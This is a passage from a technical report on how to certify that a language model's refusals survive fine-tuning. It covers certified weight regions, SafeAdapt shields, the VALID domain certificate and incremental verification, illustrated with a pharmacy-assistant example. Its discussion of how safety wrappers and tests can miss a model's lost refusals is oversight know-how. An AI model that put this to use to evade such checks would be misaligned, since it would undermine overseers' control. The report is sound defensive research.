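Wołczyk and colleagues computed their guarantees on the training examples, which doesn't establish the same accuracy on new ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues added a correction for limited samples and the search for a large box. In their tests, InterContiNet's intervals tended to collapse, which left it little room to learn. They excluded its successor, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), because its guarantee isn't strictly sound. *HINT* generates the intervals with a second network, whose weights can change without a hard limit.

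On two digit-recognition tasks, the new method took 43 seconds on average, InterContiNet took 70 and ordinary training took 16. The search for the box took only 13 of the 27 extra seconds. Much of the rest probably comes from training under the limits. The developer has to repeat that training at every update, so the number of updates needed to make up for the added time depends on both the search and the training.

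### Several updates and several requirements

The pharmacy can make any number of updates inside one region. Small losses can't accumulate from month to month, because the region's limits stay fixed as the model changes.

A new requirement needs its own region. Suppose that in March the pharmacy also forbids the assistant to reveal other customers' prescriptions. The pharmacy then computes a second box around the March model, and later updates have to stay where the two boxes overlap. If the first box allows w₁ from 1.81 to 2.19 and the second allows 1.85 to 2.40, later updates must keep w₁ between 1.85 and 2.19. The overlap always contains the March model, but after enough requirements it may be too narrow for the assistant to learn anything.

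If the pharmacy has kept examples of the older requests, it can instead compute one new box around the current weights for all its requirements. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this with 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 stored examples. On their hardest digit test, their method with 15,000 examples outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old examples.

The team suggests that a company could also publish a region along with its model and require customers to stay inside it. Anyone who has the new weights can easily check compliance by comparing each weight with its two limits. For customers who keep their weights secret, *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a change is small, has low rank or affects few weights. Such a proof doesn't show that the refusals survived unless the company has certified every change of that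 kind.

### Tests on digits and photographs

The team's first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, so it was far smaller than a language model. In the easiest version, the network is given the task each image belongs to, and all the methods kept most of their accuracy. In the hardest version, it has to choose among all the digits seen so far. The new method was competitive with the others in this version over 100 runs, and it also provided a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which most of them lack.

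This hardest version also shows how much the shape of the region matters. After the first task, the network is so biased toward the first two digits that its parameters may have to move far before it predicts any others. With an ordinary certified region, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20.

The team then used lookahead data, a small sample from the next task, to estimate which weights mattered most for that task. They used two measures of importance and froze the other weights, so the search could make room for the important ones to change.

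| Share of weights frozen | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.53 ± 0.29 | 0.45 ± 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.67 ± 0.19 | 0.64 ± 0.26 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.12 |

*Accuracy on the second task with lookahead data and two measures of importance, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report it: mean and standard deviation over 15 runs.*

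The rise in accuracy from 0.20 to 0.73 is too large to be chance, but an individual run could easily end up below 0.6. The result also depends heavily on the share of frozen weights. With 95% of the weights frozen, the network did worse than without lookahead data. Without such data, freezing weights that mattered for the old task raised accuracy to at most 0.39.

Unsuitable lookahead data can make a region useless but not unsafe, because the search must still prove that every model in the box meets the specification. The pharmacy could use a few leaflets for next month's medicines as lookahead data. In the two-weight example, this could produce a long, thin box. If the leaflets mainly require w₁ to fall, a box that lets w₁ fall by 0.45 and w₂ by 0.03 is more useful than one that lets each fall by 0.19, even though the first box has a smaller area.

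For photographs, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and a pretrained ResNet18 network. They trained the whole network on the first task but fine-tuned only its last part afterwards, so the region covers only that part. When the network had to tell animals from vehicles as the kinds of animal and vehicle changed, it was consistently more accurate than networks trained with competing methods. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved, as expected of a worst case.

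### What the language-model tests certify

The remaining experiments use language models only to produce embeddings. In the first, the team froze five embedding models, including one from OpenAI. Each model turned a comment into a list of numbers, which a linear layer used to decide whether the comment was hateful. The team trained this layer on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments, and computed a region for its weights. They then updated the layer on five other hate-speech collections, such as Hatemoji, which tests detection of hate expressed with emoji.

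The second experiment began with a classifier for positive, neutral and negative sentiment in English, and updated it on text in other languages.

In both experiments, the guaranteed minimum on the original task was high enough to be meaningful, and accuracy on the new task was often close to a baseline trained with elastic weight consolidation. However, the comparison is uneven because the baseline in the hate-speech test used only M2-BERT's embeddings, and other models could have beaten it just by having better embeddings.

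The team calls these results the first empirical evidence that such guarantees are achievable in real language-model applications. The claim is reasonable for classifiers built on embeddings, but none of the certified models writes text or refuses requests, so the certificates don't show that a chat assistant's refusals would survive fine-tuning.

Freezing the embedding also avoids the main difficulty, because with a fixed input and one linear layer, interval bounds give the exact worst score for each comment, as they did for the refusal score with two weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) had already derived bounds for changes to a single layer, including the last.

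The pharmacy could still use a certified classifier by placing it in front of the assistant. If the classifier flags a dose-change request, the software sends a fixed refusal and the assistant never receives the message. Fine-tuning the assistant then can't affect that refusal, and a certified region would protect the refusal when the pharmacy retrains the classifier.

The calculation would also extend to generated text if fine-tuning changed only the language model's last layer, which turns the final activations h into a score for each token. Suppose the base model answers a listed request with a refusal of 15 tokens under greedy decoding. If each weight may move by at most a, the lead of the chosen token over any other token shrinks by at most

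2a Σ|hᵢ|

If 2a times the sum of the absolute values in h is less than the lead at all 15 positions, the updated model writes the same refusal word for word. For example, if the smallest lead is 0.5 and the absolute values in h add up to 2,000, a must be below 0.000125. The argument fails for models that also use these weights to read the prompt, because h then changes too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues didn't test this method, and changing a single layer so little might not be enough for the model to learn forty leaflets.

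### Depth, attention and activation functions

Interval bounds become looser as a network gets deeper. For example, if one unit in a block computes p = 2h, another computes q = h, and the block outputs p − q, the output always equals h. But interval bound propagation treats p and q as independent and combines the lowest p with the highest q.

| | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
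| After one block | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| After two blocks | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.8 to 2.8 |

The width triples at each block. If the output is a refusal score, the method can't certify the refusal after two blocks, although the true score never falls below 0.8.

Intervals in the early layers pass through every later layer, so they widen the final bounds most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the early layers of a sufficiently deep network to be effectively frozen. They say the method can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models, which is true only in the sense that the calculation would still run.

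*InTAct* (2025) restricts changes layer by layer, which avoids having to carry bounds through the whole network. Its guarantee holds only while the network's activations stay within ranges observed on earlier tasks, so it may not cover an unusually worded request.

Transformers add attention, which multiplies queries by keys and turns the results into weights with softmax. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) showed how to compute sound interval bounds for these operations, so attention doesn't rule out certification, but the bounds can be very loose. Suppose attention combines two tokens whose scores both lie between −1 and 1. Each attention weight can then range from 0.12 to 0.88. The two weights always add up to 1, so if both tokens carry the value 1, the output is exactly 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and returns a range from 0.24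 to 1.76.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes this error by finding the exact minimum of the weighted sum over all permitted scores. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) replaces constant limits with linear functions, which preserve some connections between quantities. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) focuses on the products between queries and keys. However, such methods were mainly developed for fixed networks with varying inputs. In a certified region the weights vary too, so every layer after the first multiplies one uncertain quantity by another.

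Activation functions are a smaller obstacle. Applying the function to both ends of an interval is sure to give the full range of outputs only if the function never switches between rising and falling. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that most common activation functions meet this condition, and ReLU and tanh do. But many language models use GELU or SiLU, which fall slightly before they rise. SiLU is about −0.14 at −3 and exactly 0 at 0, so applying it to those two ends gives a range from −0.14 to 0, although the function falls to −0.28 between them. A certificate based on the two ends could therefore be false. This is easy to correct by having the program check whether the interval contains the function's lowest point and, if it does, include the value there in the range.

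### Independent samples

Even an exact bound covers only the requests used to calculate it. If the pharmacy had computed its region from the first dose-change message alone, it could have chosen a = 0.9. That region contains many models that grant the second request. A search that adjusts thousands of limits can also overfit its sample, so the pharmacy needs to check the finished region on new requests.

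Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say to use held-out examples, but their printed algorithm uses the same sample for training and for finding the region. Anyone who follows the algorithm literally loses the statistical guarantee for new requests, though the certificate remains valid for the sample.

A single test on fresh requests can cover every later update. The pharmacy fixes the region, then draws 2,995 new requests and uses interval bounds to check whether every model in the region refuses each one. If all the requests pass, the 0.1% limit holds for every model in the region at once, so the pharmacy doesn't have to divide the risk of error among its updates. It divides that risk only among the saved boxes, if it checks more than one.

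Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the looser limits from Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities. When they recompute a region from stored data, they draw 200 examples per task. With that many examples, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 8.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a different certificate, an upper bound on how often an update changes answers it was supposed to leave alone. It also requires that the requests used for the check play no part in training or choosing the update. If none of those answers has changed, its main test needs 451 requests to establish a bound of 2% at 95% confidence, compared with 149 for a test of fixed size. The extra requests allow the developer to look at the results after every request and stop at any time.

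If the forty new medicines lead to new kinds of dose-change requests, the pharmacy has to check the region again with those requests, even if all the weights are still inside it.

### Which refusals an average protects

The certificate limits only an average, so an update inside the region can still remove some of the base model's refusals, such as all those about blood thinners.

The hate-speech tests put a lower bound on macro-accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on hateful comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. A classifier with a guaranteed macro-accuracy of 80% could still miss 40% of the hateful comments if it classified every harmless one correctly.

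Interval bound propagation checks requests one at a time, so the pharmacy can learn more about its own sample than an average. If the method certifies 980 of 1,000 requests, the pharmacy has a list of 980 refusals that no update inside the region can remove. The pharmacy can also make each blood-thinner request in the sample a separate condition in the search, so the region protects all of those refusals. The region will usually be smaller, and it still won't protect the refusal of every blood-thinner request a customer might write.

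## Methods from planning for updating a policy safely

Certified regions for classifiers limit an average, because nobody can list every comment or customer message. If the environment is small enough, a program can list every situation where a mistake is possible and certify each one. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker did this in April 2026 with *SafeAdapt*, a method for retraining programs that choose a sequence of actions.

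Such a program follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Suppose a robot fetches boxes from the pharmacy's stockroom. Its state is the square of floor it stands on, its actions are steps in four directions, and its policy is a neural network that gives each step a probability. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, making actions that led to a reward more probable. If the pharmacy rearranges the shelves and retrains the robot, all the rewards come from the new layout, so nothing in the training preserves the steps that kept the robot away from the stairs in the old one. Fine-tuning on leaflets likewise doesn't reward refusals.

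### Certifying every dangerous state

SafeAdapt works in four steps.

1. An engineer writes a labelling function U(s, a). It returns 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise.
2. A program lists the safety-critical states, those with at least one action labelled 1, and records which actions are safe in each.
3. A search finds a large box around the base policy's parameters in which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state. It uses the same interval bounds as certified regions for classifiers.
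4. The developer retrains the policy with any gradient method, and the software clips each parameter to its interval after every step.

The engineer needs to know only which actions are dangerous, not everything the actions do. A rule such as "never step towards an adjacent hole" is enough to label a whole map.

The search needs a smooth measure of safety, so it uses the total probability of the safe actions. If m actions are safe and their total exceeds m/(m + 1), the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that.

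Below this threshold, the policy can switch to an unsafe action even when the total probability of the safe actions rises. Suppose two actions are safe, with probabilities of 45% and 15%, and one is unsafe, with 40%. The policy takes the most probable action, which is safe. If training changes these probabilities to 38%, 23% and 39%, the total for the safe actions rises from 60% to 61%, but the most probable action is now the unsafe one.

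The theorem covers every policy in the box, including those that occur only partway through retraining. It assumes that the states and actions are finite, that every safety-critical state has a safe action, that the base policy already passes the threshold, and that the agent always takes the most probable action. It guarantees safety only in the old environment. It also doesn't guarantee that any policy in the box reaches its goal, because a robot can stay safe by walking in circles away from the stairs.

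### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

The team tested the method on two simple games. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, which are in different places in the old and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, whose positions also differ between the tasks. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Before computing a region, the team trained each base policy further until it chose a safe action in every safety-critical state.

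| Game | Retraining | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | Elastic weight consolidation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
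| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

*Averages over ten runs on a 4 by 4 lake and a 5 by 5 apple field. Before retraining, the reward on the old task was 1.00 for Frozen Lake and 1.96 for Poisoned Apple.*

The Frozen Lake figures are consistent with a map that has eight safety-critical squares. If so, unrestricted retraining lost the safe choice on only one of them in each run, yet nine of the ten agents fell into a hole, presumably because that square lay on their path. A high average could similarly hide the loss of the pharmacy's most common refusals.

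In Poisoned Apple, all the retrained agents played the old task safely, so the certificate made a difference only in states they didn't reach during the test. The certificate also didn't preserve skill, since SafeAdapt's agents earned less than half their original reward on the old task.

On a larger lake of 8 by 8 squares, the share of critical states with a safe choice fell to 0.49 after unrestricted retraining and 0.79 with elastic weight consolidation. SafeAdapt kept it at 1.00 but solved the new task in only 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods. (Ten runs that each succeed or fail can't average 88%, so the figure probably comes from eight.)

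The comparison with elastic weight consolidation may be somewhat unfair, because the team reports only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safe choices.

### Changing a model of the world together with its proof

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) covers a different kind of update, made by engineers who verify control software. It starts from a model, which here means a description of the environment rather than a neural network. For a car that must stop before an obstacle, the model consists of equations of motion, a control program that restricts when the car may accelerate, and a computer-checked proof that the car never hits the obstacle.

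The proof relies on the car always being further from the obstacle than its braking distance, v²/2B, where v is its speed and B is its maximum deceleration. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If worn brakes reduce its maximum deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres.

A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof and returns a changed model with its own proof. The simplest one replaces B with a measured value in the equations, the control program and the proof at the same time. Others add sensor noise or let an obstacle move, and adjust the control program and the proof to match.

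If nobody knows which model is right, the car can keep several. It takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when the observed motion contradicts it. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car stays safe if one of the models it started with is accurate. In a simulation of cruise control with an unknown error in the acceleration, their method had no collisions over 1,000 rounds of training, while an earlier method had 204.

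This kind of update changes the description of the world and the limits derived from it. The learned policy can change in any way, because the software removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, but the proof doesn't cover what the policy would do if every action were available. For the pharmacy, the closest equivalent is a doctor changing a customer's dose from one tablet to two, which changes both the rule about permitted doses and the proof that the software enforces it.

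Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, and nobody has shown how to transform a proof about a language model's refusals to match the new weights. This would probably be much harder than transforming the car's proof, because that proof refers to quantities with a known meaning, such as B, while a single weight in a language model rarely has a known meaning.

### Shields

Fulton and Platzer's car is safe because a component outside the learned policy restricts the car's actions. Researchers call such a component a shield when they compute it from a safety rule and a simplified description of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that either gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

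A shield has to intervene early enough to prevent an accident. A car heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so intervening in the last metre is useless. The computation of a shield therefore treats the problem as a game against the environment and rules out every state from which the environment could force an accident. SafeAdapt's labels are based on only the next step. That is enough when every dangerous state has a safe action, but the car has no safe action left ten metres from the edge. Anisimov and colleagues suggest, as future work, deriving the labels from a shield.

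A shield's guarantee hardly depends on how the policy works internally, so it still holds after retraining. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow in which software computes the shield once, before training starts. But the guarantee does depend on the description of the environment. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that methods that learn this description from data can provide provable safety only if the description's accuracy is also formally guaranteed.

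### A bound that doesn't contain the updated weights

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) applies a similar safeguard to a language model. Its method, VALID, is meant to keep a chatbot on its subject, for example to stop people from using a health assistant to plan tax fraud. VALID requires a second, much smaller language model G, called the guide, trained only on text about the permitted subject.

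1. The main model L writes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The software counts the tokens in y, N, and calculates log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)), which shows how much more probable the answer is under L than under G.
3. If the result is at most kN, where k is a fixed threshold, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T rejected answers, the software declines the request.

Let M be the whole system. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x, including one that an attacker has designed,

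M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof has two cases. If L(y | x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), the software always rejects y, so the user never receives it. Otherwise, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and there are at most T attempts.

The right-hand side contains k, N, T and G, but neither L nor its weights. The pharmacy can therefore replace L with any updated model, even one that an attacker has fine-tuned, without changing the bound. This guarantees the bound in advance for a complete language model of any size. The guarantee requires the pharmacy to keep k, T and the guide fixed, and the software to calculate L(y | x) for the decoding method it uses. If the software decodes greedily but calculates the ratio from ordinary sampling probabilities, the bound can fail, because greedy decoding produces the same answer every time, however small its calculated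 probability.

If k is 3, T is 1 and the answer has 20 tokens, each token multiplies the bound by 8 (2³) times that token's probability under the guide.

| Answer | Typical token probability under G | Factor per token | Bound for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on tax fraud | 0.01 | 0.08 | about 10⁻²² |
| Advice on storing tablets | 0.2 | 1.6 | above 1, so no limit |

In their medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. They limited the probability of each answer in a set of off-topic answers to 10⁻⁵, and with this limit the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. They also used a benchmark of medical questions, counting an answer only if it was both correct and accepted. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

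These limits apply to each text separately. If an attacker would accept any of a million versions of the same advice, and each has a limit of 10⁻⁵, the limits add up to 10, so they don't limit the probability that the model produces at least one version. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. The company would handle about 315 million requests in that year, so this limit is low enough for a few forbidden texts but not for thousands.

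VALID is a poor fit for the pharmacy's main rule. "Take two tablets a day" is ordinary text on the permitted subject, so the guide gives it a fairly high probability. The guide does not take the prompt as input, which protects it from attackers but also means it can't distinguish a correct dose from a wrong one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, using the example "Once a year", which is a fine answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about showers.

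An update can also make the system less useful without affecting the bound. If the assistant is trained on forty new medicines whose names weren't in the guide's training data, the guide will probably give correct answers about them a low probability, and the software will reject many of those answers. The pharmacy would then have to retrain the guide and recalculate the bounds. This is an inference, since Emde and colleagues didn't test VALID before and after an update.

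Other guarantees around a language model do depend on its weights. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks each claim as the model completes it, and goes back to rewrite any claim that a separate guardrail model scores as risky. It uses a sample of the system's answers to calculate an upper limit on the remaining risk. The limit assumes that the language model and guardrail stay fixed, so the developer has to collect a new sample after an update. The limit is also based on the guardrail's scores, so it doesn't count harmful claims that the guardrail misses.

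### Whether a wrapper hides the loss

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield may mask the loss of safe behaviour rather than prevent it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* presents much the same fact as an advantage, because a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid danger. The agent may therefore never learn to avoid danger itself.

Tests of final answers could easily miss this loss. Suppose a filter behind the pharmacy's assistant stops all but one in 10,000 answers that state a new dose. The assistant writes such an answer to 0.1% of dose-change requests before an update and to 50% afterwards. After the update, customers would receive a new dose in response to only 0.005% of these requests, so a test of 2,995 final answers would find no violation 86% of the time. The assistant would have lost half its refusals, leaving only the filter to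 stop those answers. If the pharmacy later used the same model on its telephone line without the filter, half of the callers who asked for a new dose would get it.

This objection is decisive against the claim that the update preserved the model's refusals, because the wrapper's guarantee applies only to the system as a whole. The objection is much weaker if the pharmacy cares only about what customers receive and controls the software that sends the answers. The pharmacy can also detect the loss by counting how often the filter is triggered, which would rise from about 3 to about 1,500 times over 2,995 requests.

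### From moves to tokens

*A*-Decoding* (2025) describes text generation in planning terms, as a search through states where the prompt is the starting state and the language model is the policy.

| Planning | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Unsafe action | A token that completes a new dose |
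| Safety-critical state | A text in which at least one next token would do so |
| Retraining for a new map | Fine-tuning on new leaflets |

Text is in one respect an easier environment than a stockroom, because choosing a token always adds that token to the existing text. The description of the environment is therefore exact within a single answer. But SafeAdapt and the work on shields described here concern agents in environments such as grids, not language models, so any account of how their guarantees would carry over is inference.

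The number of states is the greatest obstacle. A 4 by 4 lake has 16 squares, but there are far too many prompts to list. The pharmacy could list a few hundred, but it would also need every partial answer that the updated model might write. If the region allows several safe tokens at each step, the partial answers multiply as quickly as the trees in model checking. Allowing only one token at each step leaves 20 partial answers for a 20-token answer, but the updated model must then repeat the old refusal word for word. In both cases, the certificate covers only the listed prompts, so it loses the feature that distinguishes SafeAdapt from a certificate for a sample.

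Sampling causes a separate problem. If an agent gives two safe actions probabilities of 45% and 15% and an unsafe action 40%, greedy choice is safe, but sampling picks the unsafe action 40% of the time. The search could require a higher total probability for the safe tokens. Limiting the chance of an unsafe token to 0.005% at every step would keep it below 0.1% over a 20-token answer. This would shrink the certified region, perhaps so much that the model could no longer learn the leaflets.

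The labels are also much harder to write, because whether a token is harmful usually depends on the text before it. "Two" completes a new dose after "Take", but not after "We close at". The labelling function can account for this, since the state includes all the text so far. However, the pharmacy would have to label up to 100,000 possible tokens for every listed text, and no rule as simple as the one about adjacent holes could assign those labels. As *Saffron-1* (2025) describes, developers usually have a judge model assess the prompt and the continuation together. Such a judge makes mistakes even on complete answers, and for unfinished ones it would also have to predict the rest, since "Take two" might continue with "minutes to read the leaflet". Every mistake in its labels would carry over to a certificate based on them.

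Software that handles text can delete words before the customer sees them, an option with no equivalent for the driver of a car. This lets Kang and colleagues wait for a complete claim before judging it. A language model also nearly always has a safe action left, because it can end its answer, though the customer might then receive half a sentence.

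## The cost of checking again after every update

Nobody can yet certify in advance that a chat assistant will keep refusing to change doses, so the pharmacy has to check its assistant again after every fine-tuning, or twelve times a year if it updates monthly. Most updates change each weight only a little, and researchers have found ways to reuse parts of the previous check, but they have tested these methods only on small networks.

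### Splitting a proof into cases

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that uses the proof for one network to speed up the proof for its updated version. IVAN uses branch and bound, in which the verifier calculates a lower bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and calculates a bound for each.

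The splits usually concern ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose a tiny network computes the refusal score

s = 2 + x − ReLU(2x)

for any input x between −1 and 1, and refuses if the score is above zero. The lowest x is −1 and the highest ReLU(2x) is 2, so interval bounds show only that s is at least 2 − 1 − 2, or −1. This bound is too loose because x can't be −1 and 1 at the same time. Splitting the problem removes the error:

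- If x is at least 0, ReLU(2x) equals 2x, so s = 2 − x, which is at least 1.
- If x is below 0, ReLU(2x) equals 0, so s = 2 + x, which is also at least 1.

The network therefore refuses for every x. The proof took three bound calculations, one for the whole problem and one for each case.

A larger network may need many more splits. With 300 ReLU units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verifier therefore uses a scoring rule to pick the splits that are likely to help most, and stops as soon as the bounds prove the property. Given enough time, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

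### Reusing the tree of splits

The splits form a tree. Its root is the whole problem, and its leaves are the cases that the verifier could prove without splitting further. Suppose fine-tuning changes the score to

s = 1.9 + 1.1x − ReLU(2.1x)

The old bounds no longer apply after an update, but the old cases still cover every x. The verifier can therefore skip the root and start with the two leaves, which takes two calculations instead of three. The score is at least 0.9 on one leaf and at least 0.8 on the other. Skipping the root is safe because the verifier recalculates the bound for every leaf with the new weights. If a leaf fails, the verifier splits it again.

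In an example by Ugare and colleagues, the original proof takes nine bound calculations and ends with five leaves, so reusing the tree cuts the number of calculations to five. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which leaves three calculations. It adjusts the scoring rule to favour splits that worked well on the old network.

The team tested IVAN on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR). For each image, the verifier had to prove that no slight change to the pixels would alter the classification. Each update either quantised the weights, storing them with fewer digits to save memory, or randomly changed every weight.

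| Network | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random changes of 2% | Random changes of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

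*How many times as fast IVAN was as a proof from scratch, as Ugare and colleagues measured it. Values below 1 mean that it was slower.*

IVAN's geometric mean speed-up was 2.4 times for the quantised image classifiers and 3.8 times for small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The largest gains came on hard proofs. In the best case, IVAN shrank a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

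None of these updates came from fine-tuning. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% changes alter a network more than fine-tuning usually does, but they didn't measure this. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a chosen direction, so it could change the network's behaviour more than random noise of the same size. With 10% noise, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

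If an update changes only the last layer, a short calculation can show that the old proof tree is still valid. Let m be the smallest margin by which the old bounds proved the property, and η the greatest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. If the property compares two outputs, the proof holds without new bound calculations as long as the change to the last layer's weights has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most m/(√2·η). For a margin of 0.5 and a length of 100, that limit is about 0.0035.

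### Intervals around the weights

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) verifies an interval network, in which every weight is a small range instead of a single number. The result still holds after an update if every weight stays inside its range. When a weight leaves its range, the program builds new ranges around the current weights and verifies those. This method puts no limits on training, but it can't guarantee that the next update will pass. A certified region, by contrast, comes with a rule that moves the update back inside the region.

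A test of the method used a network that predicts a person's movements for a robot. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and kept learning while in use. After each of 100 training steps, the program checked that the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within fixed limits.

| Method | All layers change | Only the last layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 11.55 s | 11.40 s |
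| Reuse the splits | 3.90 s | 3.94 s |
| Reuse the splits and use intervals | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| Also keep the results for unchanged layers | – | 0.12 s |

*Average time per check, as Wei and Liu measured it.*

When only the last layer changes, the program can reuse the bounds it calculated for the earlier layers. With all three shortcuts, the check was about 94 times as fast. The faster checks proved the property for 93.7% of the input region, compared with 94.4% for the slow check, so neither gave a complete proof.

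These savings would probably be much smaller for the pharmacy. Wei and Liu used updates of a single gradient descent step and made the intervals five times as wide as the largest change in one step. Fine-tuning on forty leaflets could take hundreds of steps, so the weights might leave such intervals almost immediately. Wider intervals would allow more change but make the bounds looser. Storing the results for unchanged layers wouldn't help much either, because LoRA usually changes matrices throughout the network, including near the start.

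### Results that don't carry over to new weights

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse a different part of the proof in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. While checking a property, their verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLU units that it has proved no permitted input can produce while violating the property. It skips those combinations when it checks a narrower property of the same network, such as one covering a smaller range of inputs. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

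A recorded conflict can become false when the weights change. Suppose one unit receives x and another receives x + 0.1. The first can't be active while the second is inactive, because x would have to be both at least 0 and below −0.1, so a verifier can safely skip that combination. If an update changes the second unit's input to x − 0.1, then x = 0.05 produces exactly that combination. A verifier that still skipped it could miss a violation and approve a bad model. IVAN avoids this error because it reuses only the list of cases and proves each one again. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore limit their method to a fixed network. The pharmacy could use their method for a series of related checks on one updated model, but the pharmacy would have to discard the conflicts before the next update.

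Proof templates also save work across several checks of one network. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) build a template by proving that any values within a certain range at one layer lead to the right answer. If a later check produces only values inside that range, the verifier can stop at that layer. After an update, it would have to prove the template again before using it.

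Reuse can also cost more than it saves. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speed-up from templates:

speed-up = 1 / (1 + g − ρ(L − k)/L)

Here L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, ρ is the share of checks that match a template, and g is the time spent making and searching the templates, as a fraction of the time ordinary verification takes. With seven layers, templates at layer 3 and g at 0.1, a match rate of 60% makes verification 1.32 times as fast. A match rate of 10% makes it 0.96 times as fast, which is slower than verifying without templates. Das and colleagues built a tool that estimates the match rate from a few checks and uses templates only if they are likely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as an earlier template method.

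### How far these methods are from a language model

The largest network in IVAN's tests had 9,508 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward units in each of its 32 layers and computes them for every token, so a 100-token prompt requires about 46 million unit computations. The units also use SiLU, a smooth curve that no finite number of splits can turn into straight pieces. Ugare and colleagues note that splitting can tighten the bounds for smooth functions such as tanh but can't make the method complete.

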